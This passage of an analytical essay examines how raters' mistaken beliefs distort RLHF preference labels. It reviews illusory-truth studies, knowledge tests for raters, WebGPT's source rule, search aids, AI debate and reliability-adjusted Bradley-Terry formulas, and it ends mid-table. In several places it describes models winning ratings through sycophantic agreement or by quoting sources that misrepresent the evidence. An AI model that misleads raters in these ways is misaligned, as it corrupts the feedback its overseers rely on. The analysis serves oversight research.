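In the dress-code study, people's direct judgments of a rule didn't match the verdicts researchers calculated from factual answers, so a preference calculated from separate answers may also differ from the one a rater would have given. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on direct judgments, because the aim is to reproduce how people judge. That advice is less convincing when people's judgments depend on a false claim, since the developer doesn't want to reproduce the mistake. As a compromise, developers could establish the facts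 separately, give them to raters, and let the raters judge the whole response.

Asking more questions can also produce more answers with no knowledge behind them. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms can still type a number between 0 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the answers dramatically, so the factual question should include that option.

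### When one answer influences the other

Asking raters two questions helps only if they answer each one independently. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a person's rating of a response's correctness almost perfectly matches the same person's rating of its overall quality. This may be because people care a great deal about correctness. But when Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another score quality, factual errors had only a modest effect on the quality scores. The contrast suggests that raters who answer both questions may judge correctness by their general impression of the response, although the studies used different texts and scales.

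Legal research suggests that judgments of what is true and what is acceptable influence each other. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a study in which jurors who first estimated the probability that a defendant committed the act were less likely to find him guilty. In other experiments, people changed their view of the evidence to fit the verdict they were forming. A rater who has already chosen the recipe might likewise become more confident that the mushrooms are chanterelles.

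In the dress-code study, the order in which people judged the rule and the features made no significant difference. That is mildly reassuring, but the rules were simple, the answers were all on one screen, and the researchers tested the effect of order on only part of the data. Everyone in that comparison also knew the rule, and people who knew it marked fewer features than people who didn't. Asking the factual question first may therefore not help if raters already know how their answers will be used.

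The self-driving car experiment used this kind of influence on purpose. After showing participants a video of good or bad driving, the researchers asked what skills the car still needed to learn. They used the answers to check whether the video had changed people's beliefs. But *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* explains that the question was also meant to make participants think hard about the car's abilities before they gave their preferences. Some of the effect on those preferences could therefore have come from the question.

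Developers could avoid the problem by giving the factual question and the value question to different people. For the mushrooms, people who know about fungi could estimate how often users are right, and ordinary raters could compare the responses under each assumption. No rater's answer to one question could then influence their answer to the other. However, developers could no longer tell whose original choice depended on a mistaken belief. That requires both answers from the same person, preferably with the factual question asked well before the rating.

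Developers who split the questions also can't combine the two groups' averages to work out what people would have chosen. If half the raters are the foragers from the earlier example and half are the less worried group, the average belief is 0.92 and the average value of a poisoning is −15.5. These averages give the recipe a value of −0.32, which favors the warning, even though every rater would have chosen the recipe.

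## Testing what raters know before they rate

To keep mistaken beliefs out of preference data, a developer could test raters' knowledge first and collect labels on each item only from people who know the facts needed to judge it. This works only if those people still act on their knowledge after a prompt contradicts it. Psychologists have studied a similar situation since 1977, mostly with trivia.

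### Whether knowledge protects

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in (fluency), and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and rate how interesting each one is. They then rate the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. The effect is the gap between the truth ratings of repeated and new statements.

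In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief in false statements even when the statements contradicted facts participants knew. Researchers had long assumed that the effect occurred only where people lacked knowledge. On that assumption, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean would not come to believe that it is the Atlantic, however often they read it. Fazio and colleagues sorted facts into well-known and obscure ones using norms, which are published records of how often people answer general-knowledge questions correctly. Participants also answered multiple-choice questions on the facts at the end of the study.

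Seeing the falsehoods could have affected the answers to those final questions. However, Fazio later found the same effect when she measured knowledge before the session. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) cites this result as one of several replications.

### Two models of the effect

Fazio and colleagues compared two models of what people do when they judge a statement. Both models use three probabilities:

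- K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact from memory.
- F is the chance that a person relies on fluency and so answers "true".
- G is the chance that a person with nothing else to go on guesses "true".

In the knowledge-conditional model, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the fluency-conditional model, people who rely on fluency answer "true" without searching their memory at all. The chance that someone accepts a false statement is therefore

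Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose that K is 0.8 and G is 0.5, and that repeating a statement raises F from 0 to 0.2. The chance of accepting the falsehood then rises from 10% to 12% under the first formula and from 10% to 28% under the second. The formulas differ most for a person who is certain to retrieve the fact (K = 1). In that case, the first gives 0 whatever F is, while the second gives F.

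The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data and the knowledge-first model did not, but this comparison assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally well for true and false statements. That is doubtful, since "the fastest land animal is the cheetah" probably brings the fact to mind more readily than the same sentence about the leopard. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) ran three new experiments in which they varied the share of true statements. The results supported the fluency-first model's prediction that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. But they couldn't reject the knowledge-first model if knowledge retrieval (K) could differ between true and false statements.

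*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact* makes a stronger case for knowledge. When K was free to differ in this way, the two models did about equally well on seven earlier datasets. The researchers then had 198 people judge true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition had its smallest effect on obvious falsehoods (0.17 standard deviations), a larger effect on plausible ones (0.25) and its largest on true statements (0.37). Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

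Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argue in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* that a smaller effect on obvious falsehoods can come from the way the task measures belief. A smaller effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge blocked it. For example, if belief follows a bell curve, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raises acceptance of one statement from 50% to 60%, but raises acceptance of a statement that almost everyone rejects from 2% to only about 4%.

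A second experiment in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact* gave 126 students either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one before each statement. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The helpful hints made the students much more accurate, but the effect of repetition stayed about the same size.

The researchers therefore disagree about the mechanism, but they all found that repetition had some effect on statements people had good reason to reject, and even the obvious falsehoods became slightly more believable.

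### Judging truth at first sight

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, looked for a way to make people use what they know. In four experiments, participants first read statements and rated either how interesting they were, which is the usual task, or how true they were. Everyone then rated the truth of the same statements and new ones.

The table shows how often 99 students in the second experiment judged false statements to be true. The researchers used norms to decide which facts the students probably knew.

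| Facts | First task | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably known | Rate interest | 46% | 56% |
| Probably known | Rate truth | 46% | 43% |
| Probably unknown | Rate interest | 55% | 67% |
| Probably unknown | Rate truth | 51% | 56% |

Judging truth at the start removed the effect for facts the students probably knew, but not for the others. This suggests that the first judgment helped by bringing knowledge to mind. If it had only made the students more sceptical or made them read more slowly, it should have removed the effect for unknown facts too.

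In this experiment, however, the difference between known and unknown facts was not statistically significant. It became significant in the third and fourth experiments, where Brashier and colleagues tested each student on the facts instead of relying on norms. They suggest that norms may be too rough a guide to what a given person knows, which is also a reason to test raters individually. The protection was still present in the fourth experiment, where students gave their second rating two days after the first.

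In the third experiment, students who had first rated interest gave known falsehoods an average truth rating of 2.66 out of 6 when new and 2.95 when repeated. Their average for falsehoods about facts they didn't know was 4.01. Knowledge therefore made about four times as much difference as repetition. It helped these students a great deal, though a reader could easily take the 2015 paper's title, which is accurate, to mean that knowledge doesn't help.

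Later work broadly supports the benefit of judging truth first. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies with null results that were probably missing, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations on average. The effect was only 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when participants had judged truth at first exposure. It was 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task instead, and 0.47 when they had only read or heard the statements.

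Raters do this kind of judging for a living, which might protect them from the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe claims more after seeing them repeated. The nearest evidence comes from content moderators, who review posts for technology companies. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, had 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rate how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. The moderators later judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, rating accuracy at the start protected them against the effect for false headlines. Because the first experiment had moderators rate interest, it doesn't show whether their normal work makes them more careful.

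Paying people to be accurate may not be enough. Brashier's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (Nieman Lab, 2021) describes experiments that offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy. The effect did not shrink, even with repeated reminders of the bonus. Ye and colleagues also found no clear benefit from warning participants that some statements might be false.

### From trivia to prompts and responses

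When a response repeats a claim from the prompt, the rater reads the claim twice within a minute or so, usually in different words. Neither the short gap nor the rewording should prevent the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 in studies with no delay between the first and second readings. In studies that reworded the statement, the effect was 0.63, based on only 16 estimates, and did not differ significantly from the effect of exact repetition.

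The rater's task also resembles the conditions in which the effect is strong, because someone reading a prompt to find out what the user wants is not judging whether its claims are true. Brashier and colleagues cite a study of questions with false premises, such as "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" People were more likely to answer such questions when the font was easy to read, even though they knew that the story is about Jonah. An informed rater could miss a false presupposition in a prompt in the same way.

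A prompt that only asks whether something is true may do less harm. Ye and colleagues reported that repetition did not reliably increase belief in headlines written as questions.

The correction should gain little from the repetition. Like the prompt, it mentions the Great Wall and the Moon, but it connects them differently, and Ye and colleagues describe a theory under which repetition helps only when the meaning stays the same. The response that endorses the claim keeps the meaning, so it may feel more familiar than the correction. However, the participants in these experiments seldom saw a rebuttal next to the false statement. A rater comparing the two responses sees both, and the correction may remind an informed rater of what they know.

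Raters' preferences can also shift less than their beliefs do. Suppose raters who reject a claim choose the correction 90% of the time, and raters who accept it choose the correction 50% of the time. If repetition makes an extra 10% of raters accept the claim, the share choosing the correction falls by only 4 percentage points. An effect that small would be hard to detect in one comparison but could matter if it pushed thousands of comparisons in the same direction.

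The effect could also grow as raters work, because a rater who spends weeks on prompts about popular misconceptions will see some of them many times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

A simple precaution would be to have raters judge whether the prompt's claim is true before they see the responses. But evidence from Brashier and colleagues suggests this would help only raters who already know the fact, so the developer would still have to find out which raters know it.

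### What a prior knowledge test would ask

A prior knowledge test asks each rater about the facts behind the particular items that he or she might rate. For the Great Wall, it could include these two questions, placed far apart:

- Which of these could an astronaut on the Moon see without a telescope: the Great Wall of China, the Panama Canal, the pyramids of Giza, or none of them?
- From how far away could a person with good eyesight still make out the Great Wall: hundreds, thousands, tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of kilometres?

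The right answers are "none of them" and "hundreds". Both questions include a wrong answer that someone who believes the misconception would naturally choose, so the test can distinguish a false belief from a lack of knowledge.

Each question should also have a "don't know" option. Brashier and colleagues included one when they tested students' knowledge with 100 questions and told them not to guess. The other two options were the right answer and the falsehood the student had seen earlier. In the third experiment, students answered 44% of the questions correctly, answered 8% wrongly and chose "don't know" for 48%. If all the wrong answers were blind guesses between the right answer and the falsehood, about as many guesses would have been right, so roughly 8 of the 44 percentage points would be due to luck. The share due to luck is probably smaller, since some wrong answers must have come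 from students who believed the falsehood.

A confidence scale would help to identify the remaining guesses. After each answer, raters could state the chance that it is right, and the developer could count only correct answers with a confidence of, say, 80% or more. Raters who want to pass would then have a reason to exaggerate, which the developer could counter by paying a bonus that falls with the square of the error. A rater who states a confidence of p earns 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong. The average bonus is highest when p equals the real chance of being right, so raters have a reason to be honest. The pass mark has to stay secret, or a rater might exaggerate anyway, giving up some of the bonus to get the work.

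Raters have to take the test before they read the prompt because seeing a claim changes how people describe their own knowledge. Speckmann and Unkelbach found that people were more likely to say they had already known a statement if the researchers had shown it to them earlier, according to PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along*. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) reports that repetition also makes people more confident in their judgments, whether or not the statement is true. Raters who take the test after rating could therefore appear better informed and more certain than they were before they read the prompt.

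Testing raters beforehand has a side effect, because it works like the truth ratings in the experiments by Brashier and colleagues. The test gives raters who know that the Wall isn't visible a reason to recall it, so they may resist the prompt better than untested raters would. This helps a developer who wants accurate labels, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how ordinary raters behave. The researcher could test a random group only after they rate, and compare their choices with those of the people tested first.

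The test could make raters who don't know the fact more likely to believe the misconception, because its answer options include it. In the experiments, repetition made unknown falsehoods more believable even when people had already rated their truth. Waiting a few days doesn't solve this, since Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 at delays of up to a week. Raters who get a fact wrong should therefore not rate the items that depend on it. Open questions, such as "What is the largest structure an astronaut on the Moon could see?", don't show raters the misconception and are hard to answer by guessing. But some people who would recognise the right answer can't produce it unaided, so the developer would lose some informed raters.

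Filler questions on unrelated facts make it harder for raters to work out which questions matter. Some fillers should have a surprising true answer. Otherwise, raters may learn that the popular answer is always wrong and pass the test without knowing anything about the Wall.

### How much screening improves the labels

Suppose 40% of raters know the relevant fact and choose the correction 90% of the time. The other 60% don't know it and choose the correction half the time. Without screening, the share of labels that favor the correction is

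0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

Now suppose that each rater first answers a question with four options. Everyone who knows the fact passes, and so does a quarter of the people who guess. Those lucky guessers are 15% of the original pool, so 55% of the pool passes in total. The share of correct labels among them is

(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.55 ≈ 0.79

Each further question removes three-quarters of the remaining guessers, as long as guesses on different questions are independent.

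| Questions | Raters who pass | Passing raters who know the fact | Labels that favor the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 66% |
| One | 55% | 73% | 79% |
| Two | 44% | 91% | 87% |
| Three | 41% | 98% | 89% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first two questions. Asking more questions cannot raise the result above 90%, because informed raters sometimes choose the false response too. They may prefer its style or think the user wanted an answer that accepted the prompt's claim.

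A "don't know" option can provide much of the benefit of a second question. If half of the uninformed raters choose it and the rest guess, one question raises the share of correct labels to 84%.

Uninformed raters often believe the misconception, though the example assumes they have no opinion. If the other 60% believed it and chose the correction only 20% of the time, 48% of unscreened labels would be right. One screening question would raise this to 90%, because raters who believe the misconception would choose the matching wrong answer and fail. Screening therefore helps most when false beliefs are common.

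A majority vote has the opposite pattern. In the original example, a vote among five unscreened raters would favor the correction about 78% of the time, almost as often as one rater who had passed one question. In the second example, the vote would favor it only about 46% of the time, slightly less often than a single unscreened rater would.

### General screening and consistency filters

Companies usually screen raters for general ability or for agreement with their own researchers. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment had passed two rounds of screening, and some still chose the sycophantic response. A general test can improve labels by selecting people who know more facts. Lin and colleagues found that moderators who thought more analytically were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

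But knowledge varies from fact to fact, even among able people. The students in the third and fourth experiments by Brashier and colleagues attended Duke, a selective university, and knew fewer than half of the tested facts. To work as well as a single question about the fact itself, general screening would have to raise the share of raters who know that fact from 40% to 73%. General ability doesn't appear to protect people from the effect of repetition either. Brashier and colleagues cite research in which the illusory truth effect was about as strong in people with higher fluid intelligence.

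Raters can also be screened for consistency rather than knowledge. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters of harm, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but without an independent measure of harm, we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better.

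These filters miss stable false beliefs, so they may improve the labels very little. Suppose 40% of raters know the fact and choose the correction 90% of the time, 30% have no idea and choose it half the time, and 30% believe the misconception and choose it 10% of the time. The developer shows the comparison twice, far enough apart that raters don't remember their first choice, and keeps only those who choose the same response both times. The share of raters choosing the correction would rise only from 54% to about 56%.

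| Check | Labels that favor the correction | Remaining raters who believe the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 30% |
| Consistency filter | 56% | 34% |
| One four-option question | 84% | 0% |

The filter removes half of the people with no idea, but only 18% of those who know the fact and 18% of those who believe the misconception. Believers therefore make up a larger share of the remaining raters. The question removes all the believers in this example because each of them chooses the matching wrong answer. In practice, a few would pass.

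The two checks would work well together. A rater who fails the knowledge test but rates consistently probably holds a false belief. One who passes the test but rates inconsistently may be careless or have no real preference between the responses.

It is uncertain whether any published preference dataset has used an item-level knowledge test. Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs for checking its raters: repeated items, reworded items, randomised order, and several items on each quality being measured. The list doesn't include questions about facts, but it is a proposal for building datasets, so it doesn't show whether existing ones have used such a test.

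### What screening costs

Testing takes time. Two questions on each of the 266 statements in the misconception experiment, plus an equal number of filler questions, would make 1,064 questions. At 15 seconds each, that is almost four and a half hours per rater. Developers could test people only on the items they are likely to rate, but they would still have to test more people than they need as raters. In the first example, 44% of the pool passes two questions, so a developer who wants 100 raters for an item has to test about 229 people.

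Some people will also look up the answers. Brashier and colleagues excluded a participant who admitted doing this. Paid raters who need to pass have a stronger motive to do it. A time limit would help, though it would also exclude slow readers.

The raters who pass may not represent the public. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers from two countries, and 60% of the raters from one country know a fact, compared with 20% from the other. Even with a perfect test, 75% of those who pass would come from the better-informed country. If the two countries also differ in how blunt they like corrections to be, screening for knowledge would shift the chatbot's style of correction toward what raters in the better-informed country prefer.

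The developer could correct the balance by giving each label from the smaller group three times the weight of a label from the larger one. This would make the results less precise, with 100 labels carrying about as much information as 75 equally weighted ones. The correction also relies on informed raters having the same values as uninformed people from the same country, and they may not. The experienced foragers, for example, feared poisoning more than other raters did.

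The answer key may also contain mistakes. Some of the statements in the misconception experiment may have been true, and a test based on that list would exclude the raters who knew they were true. Developers could recheck the answers to questions that people with relevant expertise often get "wrong".

Screening works worst for facts that hardly anyone in the pool knows. Brashier and colleagues chose obscure facts that only about 1% of people could recall. If 1% of raters know a fact and everyone else guesses, about 26% will pass one question, and only 4% of those will know the answer. After two questions, 7% of raters remain, and 86% of them guessed both times. If they behave like the raters in the first example, they will favor the correction in only about 56% of their labels. A developer could keep adding questions until almost everyone who passes knows the fact, but would then have to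 test about 100 people to find each rater, so it would be cheaper to hire a specialist.

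## Checks that do not depend on what raters already know

When few raters know a fact, a developer can give them evidence while they rate or let them hear both sides argue. The developer can also leave the rating process unchanged and account for raters' likely mistakes when training the reward model.

### Rating against quoted sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages from the pages they found, and write answers citing those passages. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum where Yu and colleagues found that about a quarter of questions contained false presuppositions.

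Contractors then compared pairs of answers. OpenAI didn't ask them to find out whether an answer was true, because it thought that independent research would be difficult and subjective. It asked them whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. Checking a claim against a passage is easier than checking it against the world, and Nakano and colleagues expected raters to agree more often when they had a clear procedure. The procedure went like this:

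1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered. A flag ended the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and rate how trustworthy its references are.
3. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer is.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the answers on several qualities, such as coherence and unsupported information, and then choose the more useful one overall.

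Contractors used their own judgment for the final choice, but were supposed to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and then to whether it answered the question. This is nearly the reverse of the InstructGPT training instructions, which put helpfulness above truthfulness.

OpenAI collected 21,500 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each on average, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. Many contractors may have skipped the detailed checks, because for most of the project 90% of comparisons required only the final choice. OpenAI used only that choice in training. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, the same rate as the InstructGPT contractors. This gives no sign that references made raters agree more, but the tasks differed, so references may still have helped.

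### What the support rule misses

The exception for common knowledge is a weakness when the claim is a popular misconception. A rater who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably think that everyone knows it, and so won't ask for a reference.

The rule also covers only claims in the answer, not those in the question. Nakano and colleagues wrote test questions for their models, including "How can I learn to use more than 10 percent of my brain?" An answer could recommend sleep and memory exercises, quote a good source for each, and never mention that people already use more than 10 percent. A rater following the procedure would find every claim supported. The recipe for the supposed chanterelles would also pass.

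Contractors might have flagged some questions with false premises as ones that shouldn't be answered. A flagged question produced no comparison, so no label favored an answer that corrected the premise. OpenAI removed the flags towards the end of the project because it felt contractors were overusing them.

Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT usually answered as if the assumptions in a question were true, and they saw this as an early sign of a broader problem with their method. Raters see only the passages the model quotes, so training rewards quoting convincing passages, even when these misrepresent the evidence. Suppose ten web pages discuss the Great Wall and only one includes the claim that it is visible from the Moon. If the model quotes that page, the rater sees a claim and a source that match. The rater can reject the source as untrustworthy but has no way of knowing about the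 other nine pages.

The researchers also tested how a question's wording affected the answers, using a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of about 20 misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Affirming questions seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. But all three models refuted the misconceptions more often than they affirmed them, and the wording had no clear effect on how often they did so. This seems to conflict with the report that WebGPT usually accepts a question's assumptions. Perhaps famous myths are a special case because many web pages debunk them, while few address the mistaken assumption behind an ordinary question.

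### Giving raters search results

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help make raters better at checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asked raters on Prolific, who could all search the web, whether each was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

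Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters.

The researchers then tested nine forms of AI help on the difficult sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Accuracy clearly improved only when raters saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help.

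When the fact-checker was right, the quotations alone raised raters' accuracy to 79.3%, from 71.3% without help, and adding the reasoning and verdicts raised it to 86%. When the fact-checker was wrong, the quotations alone did no measurable harm, but raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than people who had no help.

The four-point gain with quotations is not statistically significant under a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers compared nine forms of help with the unaided group, so the correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the gain's p-value was 0.023. A follow-up with 264 people found slightly higher accuracy with quotations (75.1%), but it had no unaided group from the same period.

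The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Professional raters may resemble this practised group more than the earlier one.

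Jain and colleagues asked whether sentences from responses were true. They did not test claims from prompts or ask which response was better. A developer could apply their result to the Great Wall example by showing raters a few passages about how far away the Wall remains visible, without adding a verdict. The passages should come from someone other than the model being rated. Otherwise, training could reward that model for quoting one-sidedly, as it could with WebGPT.

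### Hearing both sides

Nakano and colleagues suggested countering one-sided sources with debate, in which one model looks for evidence for a claim and another looks for evidence against it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on people whose general beliefs about the subject the researchers already knew.

Researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

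Each judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds of argument with one or two AI advisers and judged the claim again. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and the judge could question both. In comparison sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, chosen at random. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind, and each session took about 11 minutes.

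| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues compared judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after hearing from a single adviser. Accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate for mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher for sceptical ones, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by about 7 points with debate, and the advantage was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser misled them.

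### When a persuasive adviser misleads

A single adviser could talk judges out of correct answers. When judges started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end (39.5% among mainstream judges). Advisers were better at correcting mistakes than at causing them. When judges started out wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, 74.7% switched to it.

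When a judge and an adviser began with the same wrong answer, the closest match to a misinformed rater reading a sycophantic response, 81% of judges were still wrong afterwards. But about 10% of judges who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one even though their adviser argued for the right one, so some of the changes in every group probably had little to do with the arguments.

The published results also allow a rough estimate of how reliable a single adviser would have to be to match a debate. After talking to an adviser that argued for the truth, judges were right about 84% of the time. After talking to one that argued for a falsehood, they were right about 37% of the time. If an adviser argues for the truth in a share *s* of sessions, then

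accuracy ≈ 0.37 + 0.47s

This reaches the 70% that judges achieved with debate when *s* is about 0.7. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79%. This assumes that judges would respond to each argument as they did in the study, although they might trust an adviser more if they knew its record. The estimate suggests that debate is most useful when nobody knows which side is right. That was nearly the case for the difficult sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues, where the fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time.

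### What debate does for a firm believer

The two groups of judges started with almost the same accuracy, so their general views on COVID-19 did little to predict whether they would misjudge a particular claim. Comparing the groups therefore reveals little about raters with a specific misconception. The judges' confidence is more useful for studying them.

Debate corrected 61.5% of judges who were wrong and had little confidence in their answer, but only 33.3% of those who were wrong with a confidence of 70 or more. A rater who is certain that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon belongs in the second group. A single adviser corrected 41.9% of that group, although the difference from debate wasn't statistically significant. Among confident judges who were right, 13.1% ended up wrong after debate, compared with 26.7% after a single adviser.

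A comparison between a correction and a sycophantic response is a short debate, since raters read an argument for each side. In the misconception experiment, many raters still preferred the false argument on the hardest items. Jain and colleagues also tried a debate without replies, in which raters read one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These raters did no better than those without help.

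The replies and questions may explain why debate worked for Rahman and colleagues but not for Jain and colleagues. But the two studies also used different baselines. Rahman and colleagues measured improvement over the answers judges gave before reading any arguments or evidence, while Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web even without AI help. A debate adds less for someone who can already look things up. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every rater web access and letting only some question the two sides.

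The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' study ran on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A newer, stronger model might be better at exposing falsehoods or better at defending them.

### Adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula

The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes changing how developers interpret ratings instead of helping the raters. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula treats every choice as an equally good sign of what a rater values. The paper's version accounts for how well a rater's choices are likely to match their true preferences, given gaps in knowledge and errors of judgment. The researchers present it as an addition to existing training methods.

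In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the method produced reward models that gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models from existing methods did. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the new weights were correct. An adjustment that assumes raters undervalue accuracy could increase its weight even if that assumption is wrong.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a related adjustment that is easy to write down. A rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with probability q and otherwise chooses at random:

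P(A preferred to B) = qσ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q)/2

Suppose the correction about the Great Wall should get a reward one point higher than the false response. Raters who know the facts would choose it 73% of the time. If half of the raters know the facts and the rest choose at random, the correction wins only about 62% of comparisons. The ordinary formula would give a reward gap of 0.47. The adjusted formula, with q set to 0.5, recovers the true gap of 1.

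Raters who hold a misconception tend to choose the response that agrees with it. Suppose that 40% of raters know the facts and choose the correction 73% of the time, while the other 60% believe the claim and choose the correction 20% of the time. The correction wins about 41% of comparisons, and the ordinary formula gives it a reward about 0.35 lower than the false response.

Setting q to 0.4 makes this worse. The formula treats 60% of the choices as coin tosses, so it has to explain the whole preference for the false response by the tastes of the informed raters. It therefore puts the correction about 0.94 below the false response. A developer who wanted to correct for the misconception would need a different formula:

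P(correction preferred) = kσ(r_correction − r_false) + (1 − k)m

Here k is the share of raters who know the facts, and m is the chance that someone who believes the claim chooses the correction anyway. With k at 0.4 and m at 0.2, this recovers the gap of 1. The developer has to estimate both numbers, and a small error in either can matter. If m were 0.2 but the developer assumed 0.3, the estimated gap would fall from 1 to about 0.3.

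### Where the reliability estimates come from

Several recent methods estimate reliability from the labels themselves. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and training the chatbot with less weight on suspicious labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons that several people have labelled. It estimates the true preferences together with how often each rater picks each option when the true preference is for one response, for the other, or for neither.

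*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a separate weight to every comparison instead of every rater. If p is the probability that the true preference points the way the rater reported, and w is the comparison's reliability, then

P(reported label) = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

When the weight w is 1, the label reflects the true preference. When w is 0, the label reflects the opposite, and at 0.5 it carries no information. This formula can represent a mistaken belief that flips a choice, which a model of random guessing can't. But if every comparison has its own weight, researchers can't tell from the data alone whether a label is unreliable or the rater's preference is unusual. The method depends on most comparisons being reliable, so that the few that don't fit stand out.

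Popular misconceptions can violate that condition. If three of five raters believe the claim about the Great Wall, a method that has only their labels will probably treat the two informed raters as wrong, just as a majority vote would. Weighting raters by their reliability on other comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. All five might agree on most of those comparisons and earn high reliability scores, so the three mistaken labels would get almost full weight.

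The estimates therefore need information from outside the labels. A prior knowledge test could measure the share of raters who know the relevant fact. The developer would still need to learn how raters who fail it tend to choose, perhaps from comparisons where the facts are already settled.

Knowing exactly what a rater believes is not always enough to work out what they value. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a similar problem, in which people misjudge what an AI system is doing. They propose modelling those beliefs to interpret people's feedback, and work out when the feedback still fits more than one account of what people value.

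In the mushroom example, suppose a developer knows that a rater puts the chance of chanterelles at 0.90 and sees the rater choose the recipe. If the rater gives the other outcomes the values used in that example, the choice shows only that the rater values a poisoning at more than −3. The rater might put it at −2 or at −0.5, which would lead to different choices when the odds are worse. The developer could narrow the range by asking about several prompts with different odds, or by asking separate questions about facts and values.

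### Which routes the three methods block

None of these studies measured how a claim in the prompt came to affect the rater's judgment, so the table below is an inference from the studies' designs.

| Effect of the claim on the rater | Quoted sources | Debate | Adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
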